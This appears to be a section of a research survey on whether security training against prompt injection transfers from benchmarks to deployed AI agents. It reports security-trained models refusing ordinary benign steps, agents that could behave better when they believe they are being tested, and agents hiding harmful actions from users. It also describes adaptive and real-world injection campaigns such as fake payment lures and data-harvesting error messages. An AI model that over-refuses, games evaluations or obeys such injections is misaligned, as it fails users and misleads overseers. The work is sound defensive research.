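Language model judges are harder to test, because their accuracy varies with what they read. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges of web agents that recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest. Developers often measure a judge's error rates once, on a labeled sample, and use them to correct every later score. Applied to attacks, let θ be the true attack success rate, s₀ the share of successful attacks the judge caught in the sample, and t₀ the share of failed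 attacks it classified correctly. If the corresponding shares for the agent under test are s and t, the corrected rate is wrong by

[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

This error can make training appear to carry over when it doesn't. In the earlier example, the judge missed more successful attacks in the trained agent's longer runs, so training seemed to lower attack success by 6 points although it had no effect. Correcting both agents' rates with the judge's error rates on the untrained agent's runs would widen the false gap to 6.7 points.

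The error can also hide a real benefit. Suppose a judge caught 90% of successful attacks in the laboratory, with no false alarms. In deployment, it still catches 90% but also wrongly flags 10% of the other runs. If training lowers the true attack success rate from 4% to 1%, the judge flags 13.2% of the untrained copy's runs and 10.8% of the trained copy's. Correcting these figures with the laboratory error rates gives 14.7% and 12.0%, so a fourfold reduction looks like a reduction of less than a fifth.

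Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't reliably help, because repetition reinforces a systematic mistake. In Ameur and colleagues' partly simulated comparison of four agents, the standard correction was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. With human labels on a random sample of runs, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

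A change of harness can make a judge less accurate even if the agent behaves identically. Deployed harnesses often summarize long histories or pass work to a second agent whose steps stay out of the main log. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, gave seven judge models the same runs in full and in shortened form, including 754 runs from AgentDojo. When the shortened log replaced a series of steps with one summary action, 31.0% of the initially correct verdicts became wrong or disappeared. Hiding a second agent's work did the same to 30.9%, and removing older history to 20.3%. Restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. A developer who wants comparable attack rates from laboratory and deployment should therefore keep full logs in both, even if the agent works from summaries.

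### Surface cues

Even when a benchmark scores a model accurately, the model may have learned to recognize something that merely accompanies attacks in its training data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested for this in small Llama-3 and Mistral models trained with SecAlign or StruQ, an older method that teaches a model to follow only the text in a marked instruction field. All their test inputs were harmless, so every refusal was a mistake.

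In one test, they put two unrelated exam questions from MMLU in the same prompt. These are the shares that each model refused to answer:

| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, original | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

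The trained models evidently treat a later request as suspect because of its position. Meta-SecAlign's developers had traced the same behavior in SecAlign to its training data, where every injection came last.

The evidence about trigger words is weaker for trained models. On 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override," their refusal rates ranged from 3 points lower to 12 points higher than the original models'. The increases of 40 to 50 points that the paper emphasizes occurred in two external filters, ProtectAI and LakeraGuard. Removing the trigger words cut ProtectAI's refusal rate from 53.9% to 23.8%, so the words caused more than half of its refusals. LakeraGuard's rate fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so something else caused most of its refusals.

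The paper also reports that trained models do worse on topics missing from their security training. But it did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, and most of the accuracy figures it uses equal the averages over both questions in the position test, so they include refusals of second questions. On the first MMLU question alone, Llama-3's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 60.0% with StruQ and 55.0% with SecAlign, while Mistral's fell from 45.5% to about 30% with either. Training clearly lowered accuracy there, but unfamiliar topics may not be the reason.

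Cues like these threaten transfer because they can be far more reliable in synthetic data than elsewhere. If one generator writes all the attacks, they may share a phrase or a position that real attackers have no reason to use. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 95% of the synthetic attacks, and 40% of attacks succeed against the untrained agent, with or without the phrase. Training teaches the agent to ignore any text containing the phrase, so attacks with it now succeed 2% of the time, while attacks without it still succeed 40% of the time. The overall success rate in the synthetic environments is then 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9%, a drop of 36.1 percentage points. If only 10% of attacks in deployment contain the phrase, the rate there is 36.2%, a drop of 3.8 points.

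In deployment, the same phrase may be common in harmless text. A manual might include an instruction to override a default setting, and an agent that has learned to treat "override" as a sign of an attack would skip a step the user needs. Security training can then reduce an agent's usefulness more in deployment than in the laboratory while providing less protection.

A developer can test whether an agent depends on a cue, such as a particular phrase, by removing the cue from attacks and adding it to harmless text. The developer also needs to run these tests on an untrained copy, because removing a phrase may make the attack less persuasive. Suppose attacks with the phrase succeed 40% of the time against the untrained copy and 2% against the trained one, while attacks without it succeed 30% and 28% of the time. The benefit of training has shrunk from 38 percentage points to 2, and the weaker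 wording can't explain that. If the trained copy also starts ignoring harmless text when the phrase is added, that is good evidence that the agent learned to react to the phrase.

Li and colleagues ran only the harmless half of this test. Their results show that position reduces the useful work the trained models do, but not how much protection those models lose when an injection comes early. A developer can also change the training data so that the cue appears equally often with and without an attack, then retrain the model. Meta-SecAlign did this for position, and benign utility rose sharply. All these tests are limited to cues that somebody has already thought of.

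### The autonomy tax and the replies to it

An agent that refuses one step may never finish its task. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) ran StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. They included no real attacks but added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs.

Many runs failed at the first step, before the agent had read any tool output, so these failures can't be responses to an injection. The original models failed to produce a valid action 2% to 3% of the time. The SecAlign models failed 46% to 47% of the time, always by refusing. In one case, an agent that had a tool for listing files replied that it couldn't interact with file systems. The StruQ models failed 76% to 77% of the time, mostly by producing output that the harness couldn't parse.

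The harness let agents retry after a failure, but they often failed again in the same way. SecAlign's version of Mistral ended only one of the 97 tasks within the ten-step limit, compared with 49 for the original. The paper calls these tasks completed, but completed and timed-out tasks add up to 100% for every model, so the figure apparently includes tasks that the agent ended with a wrong answer. By this count, the original Llama-3-8B completed 86.6% of the tasks, while *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* found a benign utility of only 27.84% for the newer Llama-3.1-8B on AgentDojo.

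Malformed output can also distort a security score. InjecAgent's usual attack success rate covers only runs with valid output, and Wang and colleagues found that the valid share ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. If only 38.7% of an agent's runs are valid and it resists 90% of the attacks in those runs, it resists between 35% and 96% of all attacks, depending on how many of the invalid runs are counted as resisted. Training that made an agent produce invalid output more often could move this score in either direction without changing how the agent treats injections.

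Li and Zhao also argue that defense training makes models less secure. On a set of 289 adversarial prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% before SecAlign training and 26.7% after it. But they built the set partly around cases where the original model refuses and the trained one complies, so some of the decline comes from the selection. Many of the prompts are also harmful requests from the user, such as one for realistic dialogue in a novel about software exploits. SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in outside data, which is a different skill from refusing a user's harmful requests.

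The paper's own results are the strongest evidence against its general claim. Meta-SecAlign failed at the first step only 5.2% of the time and ended 85.6% of its tasks within the limit. It starts from a newer Llama model than the others, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference from their 47% and 77% is too large for that to matter much. SecPO and PIPETTE also kept benign utility close to the original models' or improved it. SecPO did so even on AgentDyn, where ignoring every instruction would have lowered utility.

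Security training doesn't have to reduce an agent's benign utility, but some methods do, and the effect varies with the model. Self-reflection training, for example, raised one small model's benign utility and lowered another's. A developer who changes the base model has to measure benign utility again, preferably on tasks that contain instructions the agent should follow.

### Whether agents recognize the test

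An agent could also resist attacks on a benchmark because it recognizes the benchmark. None of these audits measured whether models knew they were being tested, or whether knowing it changed their response to injections, so the audits can't show how much of a measured training effect would disappear in deployment for this reason.

The closest these audits come to showing that models recognize tests is an untested suspicion in AgentDyn. AgentDyn bases its main comparison on older models because newer ones, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, have probably been trained on AgentDojo's standard attack message. Even if they have, a model can learn to ignore a familiar message without recognizing that it is being tested. Rewording the message would remove that protection, but an agent that recognizes the test from its surroundings would stay on guard.

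AgentDojo contains many such hints. Its people and companies are invented, and its websites are a few lines of plain text. AgentDyn uses realistic web code and some genuine details, such as GitHub's real notification address. A developer could run trained and untrained copies of a model through the same tasks and attacks in both styles, then check whether training helps less in the realistic one. A smaller benefit there wouldn't by itself show that the missing hints were the cause, because web code also changes the text around the injection and may make it harder to notice.

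A second experiment avoids that difficulty by keeping every page the same and changing one line of the system prompt, which labels the session as either a test or live. If the change affects attack success much more for the trained copy than for the untrained one, the training has taught the agent to behave well when it believes it is being tested. If the change makes no difference, the agent may not believe the label, so the developer would also need to ask the agent, in separate copies of the same runs, whether it thinks the session is a test or live.

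## Tests against attackers who adapt to the defense

A benchmark stays the same when a developer trains a new agent, but attackers change what they do. They therefore pose a different problem from an unfamiliar environment. A customer's website may have a layout that the agent never saw in training, but nobody chose that layout because the agent handles it badly. The developer can collect examples, test both copies of the agent on them, and expect the results to stay useful. An attacker looks for whatever the training missed, and will leave out a stock phrase if the agent has learned to ignore attacks that contain it.

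### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Their forecasting models had roughly the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t),

where y_t describes the economy in period t, x_t includes the government's policy choices and ε_t stands for random shocks. Economists estimated θ from past data, then varied x to compare policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes those expectations, so θ changes too.

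Lucas's main target was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Models fitted to past data implied that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanent inflation. But suppose a firm hires more workers when prices rise because it thinks demand for its own product has grown. Once the firm expects all prices to rise every year, it has no reason to hire more workers when they do.

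Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run, because forecasters kept re-estimating them and people usually adjust slowly. But accuracy under the current policy doesn't show what a new policy would do. Similarly, a developer might predict next week's attack success rate from last week's logs without knowing how attackers will respond to the next round of training. The selection diagram includes this response as the arrow X → A, but the developer can't estimate its size from data gathered before the training.

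Economists sometimes predict how people will respond to a policy by modeling what those people want and know. An adaptive test does something similar by experiment. The tester gives an attacker a goal, some information and a number of attempts, and lets it respond to the agent. The more closely this attacker resembles real ones, the more useful the result is for predicting the agent's security in deployment.

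### Average success and the best attack found

Let r(a) be the success rate of attack a against the trained agent. A static benchmark measures the average Σ_a p(a) r(a), where p(a) is the share of test cases that use attack a. An attacker who can find any attack in a set F, and keeps the best one, achieves

max_{a∈F} r(a).

Reweighting changes only the shares p(a), so the result can't exceed the success rate of the most successful old attack. But F may contain attacks that nobody had written when the benchmark was built, so reweighting gives at most a lower bound on the success rate of the best attack.

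Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how large the gap can be for ten defenses and five models. A language model revised each injection over six rounds. It wasn't told which defense was in place, and it learned only how many of the user tasks exposed to the injection ended in a successful attack. These are some of the results for an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an old model, on AgentDojo tasks:

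| Defense | Static attack, one wording | Adaptive attack, six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The first three filter what the agent reads, while DRIFT mainly restricts what the agent can do. PIGuard's static results were all zero, so no reweighting of them could have predicted 28.0%. The experiment shows a weakness of static testing, but it doesn't measure the effect of training because none of the ten defenses is a security-trained model.

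The success rate of adaptive attacks still depends on the user's task. Against PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked. A developer therefore also needs to reweight adaptive results to match the mix of workflows in deployment.

An adaptive test can also be weaker than a static one. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier search methods the same number of runs, and the best of them succeeded 5.7% of the time against DataFilter, compared with 12.6% for the static attack. A real attacker would use the static attack, so developers should include static attacks when they look for the best one. They should also name the search method they used.

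Security-trained models, like filters, can fail against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against the security-trained model Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they were testing whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take. The 96% therefore doesn't show how many real attackers would make that effort.

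Static tests can even put two training methods in the wrong order. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two ways of teaching a model to respond as if an injection were absent. One trains the model to reproduce the original model's answer to the clean prompt. The other, activation consistency training, works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last few positions before it starts to answer. It minimizes

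Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h(injected)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean)[ℓ, t]‖²,

where h gives the activations of the model in training at layer ℓ and position t, and h₀ gives those of the original model.

On one static benchmark, attacks on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 4.4% of the time after training on answers and 29.6% after training on activations. The order reversed when the researchers trained a separate attacker against each version and allowed it eight attempts per case. Attacks then succeeded in 62 of 108 cases (57.4%) after training on answers and 40 (37.0%) after training on activations. Both methods helped, since attacks on the untrained model succeeded nearly every time. The same order might not hold for agents, because the test used single requests without tools and the attacker's only goal was to make the answer begin with a particular word.

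### What repeated attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attack attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 50% after about 693. A reported success rate of 0.1% therefore means little unless the report also gives the number of attempts.

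Attempts are rarely independent. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on 1% of tasks and no chance on the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts on each task, attacks will have succeeded on only about 1% of tasks. Attempts can also be linked because the attacker reuses one injection. If an injection has a 0.1% chance of working on every agent and otherwise works on none, sending it to 100 agents leaves the chance of any success at 0.1%, but a success would compromise all 100.

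In each of these examples, 100 attempts produce 0.1 successes on average. Dependence between attempts changes how the successes cluster but not their expected number. The expected number matters more to a criminal who emails thousands of people than to one who wants a particular victim's data. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts, because p rises from one attempt to the next.

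Researchers also need to state what they count as an attempt. The attackers that Shah and colleagues trained had eight attempts per test case, but each had already made about 19,200 practice attempts against the target model. A real attacker with an account on the same service could also practice in private, then send the victim a single email.

### How far attacks pass between models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

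Attackers made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. Only 0.5% succeeded, but attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, so the low rate per attempt doesn't show that the model resists persistent attackers. If attempts had been spread evenly across scenarios and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have been expected to succeed in about 30. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, although the gap may also reflect attackers' choices about where to spend their effort.

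In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply, so the success rates leave out harmful actions that the agent didn't hide. Opus 4.5 hid only 24% of the harmful actions it took, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time against other vulnerable models but never against Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attackers could reuse an attack from one model on the next, which may explain part of this difference, and 44 attacks is a small sample.

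Because of this asymmetry, testing a newly trained agent with old attacks may make it look safer than it is. A developer who tested Opus 4.5 only with the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL would have measured an attack success rate of 0%. Attacks that beat an untrained copy of an agent may be just as poor a test of the trained copy, although the competition compared different models rather than two copies of the same one.

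Attackers can sometimes reuse an attack on different targets. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios designed for the competition and against nine models. Someone who finds such an attack on one product can try it on many others with little extra effort.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Developers can prepare an agent for attackers who adapt by training it against attackers that do so. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and an agent together, both based on Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker can use the agent's visible actions to revise its next injection during the same run. Each also practices against earlier versions of the other, which helps the agent stay resistant to old attacks. In a final stage, two other models carry out tasks while the trained attackers try to divert them, and the agent learns to imitate those models'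 successful runs.

In the main test, the researchers used an attacker from the same joint training and ran each case three times. The attacker succeeded in 41.3% of runs against the original model, 25.8% after joint training and 0.2% after the imitation stage. Benign utility rose from 77.9% to 80.5%.

Training another copy only on fixed attacks cut the success rate of fixed attacks by more than 60%, from 13.1% to 5.0%, but cut the adaptive attacker's success rate by only about a quarter, from 41.3% to 31.0%. Training on fixed attacks therefore gave some protection against an attacker that adapts, but much less than the test with fixed attacks suggested.

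Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent on the AgentLAB benchmark against GPT-5.4, an attacker it had not faced in training. GPT-5.4 had one attack per case and could revise it at most once. Its attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time against the original model, 15.8% after joint training and 14.1% after the imitation stage. Most of the benefit of joint training therefore carried over. The imitation stage had stopped nearly all the remaining attacks by the familiar attacker, but it made no clear difference against GPT-5.4, because the 1.7-point drop over 949 cases could be chance. The new attacker may not be the only reason for the weaker result, since AgentLAB also has different attacker goals.

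In another test, the researchers stopped training the agent and continued training an attacker against it. The attack success rate never rose above 0.59%. This result is weaker evidence than the test with GPT-5.4, because the attacker had been trained jointly with the agent and shared its base model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers based on other models could find weaknesses that theirs missed.

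The benefit of the training also depends on the number of attempts. The researchers ran up to eight attacks per case, using four attackers from the joint training. They compared the finished agent with a copy that had skipped joint training and imitated runs collected under fixed attacks. These are the shares of 1,187 cases in which at least one attack succeeded:

| Attempts per case | Imitation under fixed attacks | Full CoER training |
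|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.00% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 18.45% | 1.26% |
| 4 | 21.31% | 3.12% |
| 8 | 23.00% | 4.97% |

The rate for the fully trained agent is about 60 times lower when the attacker has one attempt, but less than five times lower when the attacker has eight. A developer who reported only the first row would greatly overstate the advantage against a persistent attacker.

Neither column follows the formula for independent attempts. Starting from 15.00%, the formula predicts about 73% after eight attempts, far above the observed 23.00%, so many cases must have resisted nearly every attack. Starting from 0.25%, it predicts 2.0%, well below the observed 4.97%. The first attack was probably weaker against this agent than some of the later ones, so the 0.2% in the main test depends heavily on which attacker the researchers chose.

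Other methods that train on strong or varied attacks, such as SecPO and PIPETTE, have also made adaptive attacks succeed much less often, even when attackers get hundreds of attempts per case. Nasr and colleagues expected training on static data to fail because training image classifiers against fixed attacks had failed earlier. Classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when developers optimized new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used. CoER's results fit that pattern fairly well, since it gave strong protection against familiar attackers and partial protection against a new one.

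### Which real attackers the tests cover

These tests all limit the attacker's budget, knowledge and goals. A criminal who hides one instruction in a mass email and never learns what happened is well within the limits on budget and knowledge, with fewer chances to revise the attack than the attacker in *AutoDojo* and less knowledge of each user than the competitors had. If the criminal wants the agent to do something the tests included, such as forwarding private messages, low success rates for adaptive attacks are good evidence that training will help. Even a low success rate could still produce many victims if the email reaches enough agents.

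A dishonest colleague who knows the victim's routine is harder to cover in a test. The competition gave attackers more information than such a colleague would have, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That claim seems too strong, because an attacker with more time or skill could find attacks that the competitors missed. In Nasr and colleagues' study, for example, an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

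An attacker can subscribe to the same agent and practice on it for weeks, but the test covers that attacker only up to the number of attempts it included. An attack success rate measured with 800 attempts is weak evidence of what 100,000 would achieve. Better language models could also make each attempt more productive, as Ma and colleagues expect for their own search, so the same number of attempts may produce a stronger attack next year.

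The tests mostly don't cover attackers who have the model's weights. These attackers can use the weights to calculate which changes would make an injection more effective, and can practice on their own computers, where the developer can't see them. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of attacker, although both groups trained models whose original weights are public. The competition did not cover attacks spread over several conversations or goals that no benchmark includes, such as nudging an agent toward a slightly worse supplier. Wallace and colleagues used their attacking model to harden GPT-5.6 against injections, but they note that it has had less training on images and on attacks that take several turns.

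A developer can keep some attackers within the limits it tested by restricting how many attempts they get. If the service blocks accounts that keep submitting injections, an attacker may get dozens of practice attempts instead of thousands, which a test with a few hundred attempts would cover. This works only if the attacker can't practice elsewhere. An attack developed on another robust model, or on a downloaded copy of the deployed model, may succeed the first time the attacker tries it on the service.

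## Evidence from deployed agents

A developer can't test an agent against every attacker before release, but it can watch what attackers do afterward and retrain the agent in response. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how they train browser agents in simulation and keep improving them after release.

### From the simulator to the product

During training, Anthropic places prompt injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognizing them and refusing to comply, even when they sound official or urgent. In the product, classifiers also scan untrusted content as it enters Claude's context, and Claude changes how it proceeds when they flag something. Anthropic's security staff keep attacking the browser agent by hand because, in the company's experience, people find more creative attacks than automated systems do. Anthropic first offered its browser extension, Claude for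 Chrome, as a research preview, then opened it to all Max subscribers once it had better safeguards and a more resistant model, Opus 4.5.

OpenAI uses a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections against its Atlas browser agent. The model sends each draft to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response, and then revises the injection several times. This gives the model an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI then retrains the agent, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed against it, and uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

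In December 2025, OpenAI announced that all Atlas users had received an agent retrained this way. It can also imitate techniques it sees real attackers use and put them through the same process. OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the retraining.

A developer who trains an agent only once has to predict how well the training will work against new attacks. Continued retraining lets the developer tolerate some wrong predictions, as long as it notices each failure and fixes it quickly. The total harm then depends on both how well the original training carries over and how long each new attack keeps working.

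Suppose ten new kinds of attack get past an agent in a year, and each succeeds 50 times a week until the developer fixes it. The developer notices eight of them and fixes each after two weeks, so these cause 8 × 2 × 50 = 800 successful attacks. It never notices the other two. If they appear at random times, they work for an average of 26 weeks that year and cause 2 × 26 × 50 = 2,600 successful attacks. The unnoticed kinds therefore account for about three-quarters of the total, and faster retraining would not reduce their share.

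Retraining can make the number of detected attacks misleading. The developer trains on the attacks its monitoring finds, so the ones that still work are increasingly those the monitoring misses. Detected successes could fall to zero while undetected ones continue. An automated attacker in the simulator likewise can't discover a weakness that depends on a feature of real websites that the simulator lacks. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved.'"

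### Figures for the model and its safeguards

Improved safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 in the browser from 8.0% to 1.4% when the attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The original safeguards in Claude for Chrome had cut it only to 7.6%. Across the four Claude models tested, the improved safeguards let through between 14% and 20% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. These figures measure the effect of the safeguards because each comparison uses the same model with and without them.

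Safeguards may have a much smaller effect against a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reported that for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, safeguards lowered the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

In July 2026, Anthropic published these results in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that describes the model's safety tests. The model reasoned before acting in all three tests.

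| Test | Attempts per scenario | Model alone: successful attempts | Model alone: scenarios with a success | With safeguards: successful attempts | With safeguards: scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding and graphical interface tests, the safeguards are probes that inspect tool outputs for injections before the model acts. The browser test uses auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The browser test took place in Claude Cowork, which always runs at least the probes, so no customer has the setup behind the 3.70% rate. The 0% rate applies only to customers who use auto mode. Anthropic did not include the setup with probes alone in the browser test, and the rate for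 that setup is probably between 0% and 3.70%.

A good result on one kind of task may not extend to another. Without safeguards, Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had an attack success rate of 0.45% per attempt in coding, slightly lower than Opus 5's. In the browser, its rate was 29.7%, eight times Opus 5's.

The harness may also explain why one model's results changed between system cards. The share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 in coding rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in the September card for Claude Fable 5.1. Both tests allowed 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. In the September tests, a classifier for dangerous cyber or biology requests could redirect a request to the older Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 7.03% in July. If both models kept their July rates, redirecting a third of the attempts would account for the whole increase. Sonnet 5, which Anthropic does not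 list among the models tested with this fallback, had a rate of about 0.3% in both cards.

In the September card, the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also depends on the test. On Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks from public competitions, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against Opus 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. But in the coding test, 2.68% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 handled about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on Gray Swan's benchmark, so some of the results reported for Fable 5.1 are actually Opus 4.8's.

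None of these figures measures the effect of security training, because the tests did not include a copy of Opus 5 trained without it. Opus 5's browser rate of 3.70% is far below Opus 4.8's 31.5%, but that again compares successive models.

### No successes in 129 scenarios

The result with auto mode inspired the headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But a test with no successes still leaves room for a true rate above zero. Let p be the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in ten attempts at a scenario. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of no successes in all 129 is (1 − p)^129. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

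p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023.

If the true attack success rate were 2.3%, a test like this would still find no successes one time in 20. At that rate, attackers would succeed in about 230 of 10,000 similar scenarios.

Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower this limit to 0.23% per attempt, but the results without safeguards suggest that they were not. About 48 attempts succeeded without safeguards, all in 11 scenarios, whereas independent successes would have been spread across about 40. Once an attack has failed in a scenario, another attempt in the same scenario adds little evidence.

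The 2.3% limit also applies only to scenarios drawn the same way as the 129 test environments. Anthropic kept these environments out of training, which makes the result more informative than a test on familiar ones. It also chose environments in which the agent always saw the attack, which makes them harder than deployments where agents miss many injections.

The attacks may also have been easier to resist. Anthropic explained in the September card that it had developed its browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. If the July attacks had the same origin, nobody had revised them against Opus 5 with auto mode on. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, attacks that had beaten a weaker model often failed against a stronger one. The zero is therefore good evidence that the system resists those attacks, but weaker evidence that it would resist an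 attacker who can practice on the finished product.

### Injections found in real use

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the web. One used fake documentation for a Python library to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 license key to fix an error, and explained how to pay the attacker in cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as authoritative and rank it first. In both, the attackers raised their sites' search rankings and hid the instructions from people by placing them outside the visible page or in its metadata.

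An agent trained in ToolHazard would be familiar with the wording of the payment lure, because one of the six attack styles in ToolHazard claims that the task has an unmet requirement. The agent would be less familiar with the lure's location on a web page. ToolHazard leaves out web browsing and puts injections in fields the agent is likely to read, whereas these attackers first had to get the agent to visit their page.

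The attack using the fake DeBank site also had a different kind of goal, which was to get the agent to recommend that site. It can succeed without the agent calling a harmful tool, so a program that checks an account or mailbox at the end of the run would find nothing wrong.

Hidden text in legal documents poses the same problem. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden prompt injections in court filings, then hidden more after getting caught. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, had warned a year earlier that such text could bias an AI tool's summary of a brief. To detect whether an injection has done this, someone has to compare the summary with one made from a copy without the hidden text.

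In December 2026, a developer found that error responses from Alibaba Cloud's own service contained instructions for AI agents to provide the computer's login name, its public IP address, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's task, instructions and tools, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The cloud queries needed none of this. Alibaba Cloud described the responses as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning such prompts.

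In synthesized environments, an injection usually comes from an outsider who has written into a tool's data. In this case, the instructions came from the company that ran the tool. As in AgentDyn, some instructions from a service are legitimate, so the agent has to judge whether the user's task justifies handing over the information.

Some attacks bypass the model's security training. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, showed that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. The model received what looked like a genuine request from the user, so there was no instruction in outside content for it to ignore. Preventing the attack requires changing the harness, and a ToolHazard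 score would not reveal the problem.

The mix of attacks may also change quickly. Criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). If these tools become widely available, people with little skill could use attacks that previously required an expert, and a developer relying on old logs would underestimate how often agents face them.

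### What field reports leave out

One confirmed attack is enough to show that attacks with a certain goal or location occur in deployment. If the laboratory tests never included that goal or location, the developer can now add it. Estimating how often such attacks succeed takes much more information.

Zscaler tested its own agent with 26 language models, and four of them made the fraudulent payment. The rate among real agents could differ from this 15%, because some models have far more users than others and real products have different harnesses. The test also doesn't show how many agents visited the site or whether any real user lost money. In the Alibaba case, the developer sent no data, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had done so. Agents elsewhere could have complied without their users noticing.

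Suppose a developer confirms 20 successful injections in a month. The true total would be 40 if it detects half of all successes, or 400 if it detects only 5%. The developer may also not know how many injections its agents read, which could plausibly be anywhere from 10,000 to a million. The attack success rate could then be as low as 0.004% or as high as 4%. Even with an exact rate, the developer would still need to know how often the same attacks would have succeeded against an agent without the security training to measure the training's effect.

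Published reports are also a selected sample. Security companies look for attacks that are new or alarming, and researchers have little reason to report an injection that every agent ignored. A rise in reports could mean more attacks, better detection or more interest in the subject.

### Field tests that could measure the effect

The random release described earlier can be a staged rollout. Customers who wait keep the previous version, so nobody has to use an agent without security training. The comparison then measures only the effect of the latest round of training, and it ends when everyone has the update, as with OpenAI's retrained Atlas agent.

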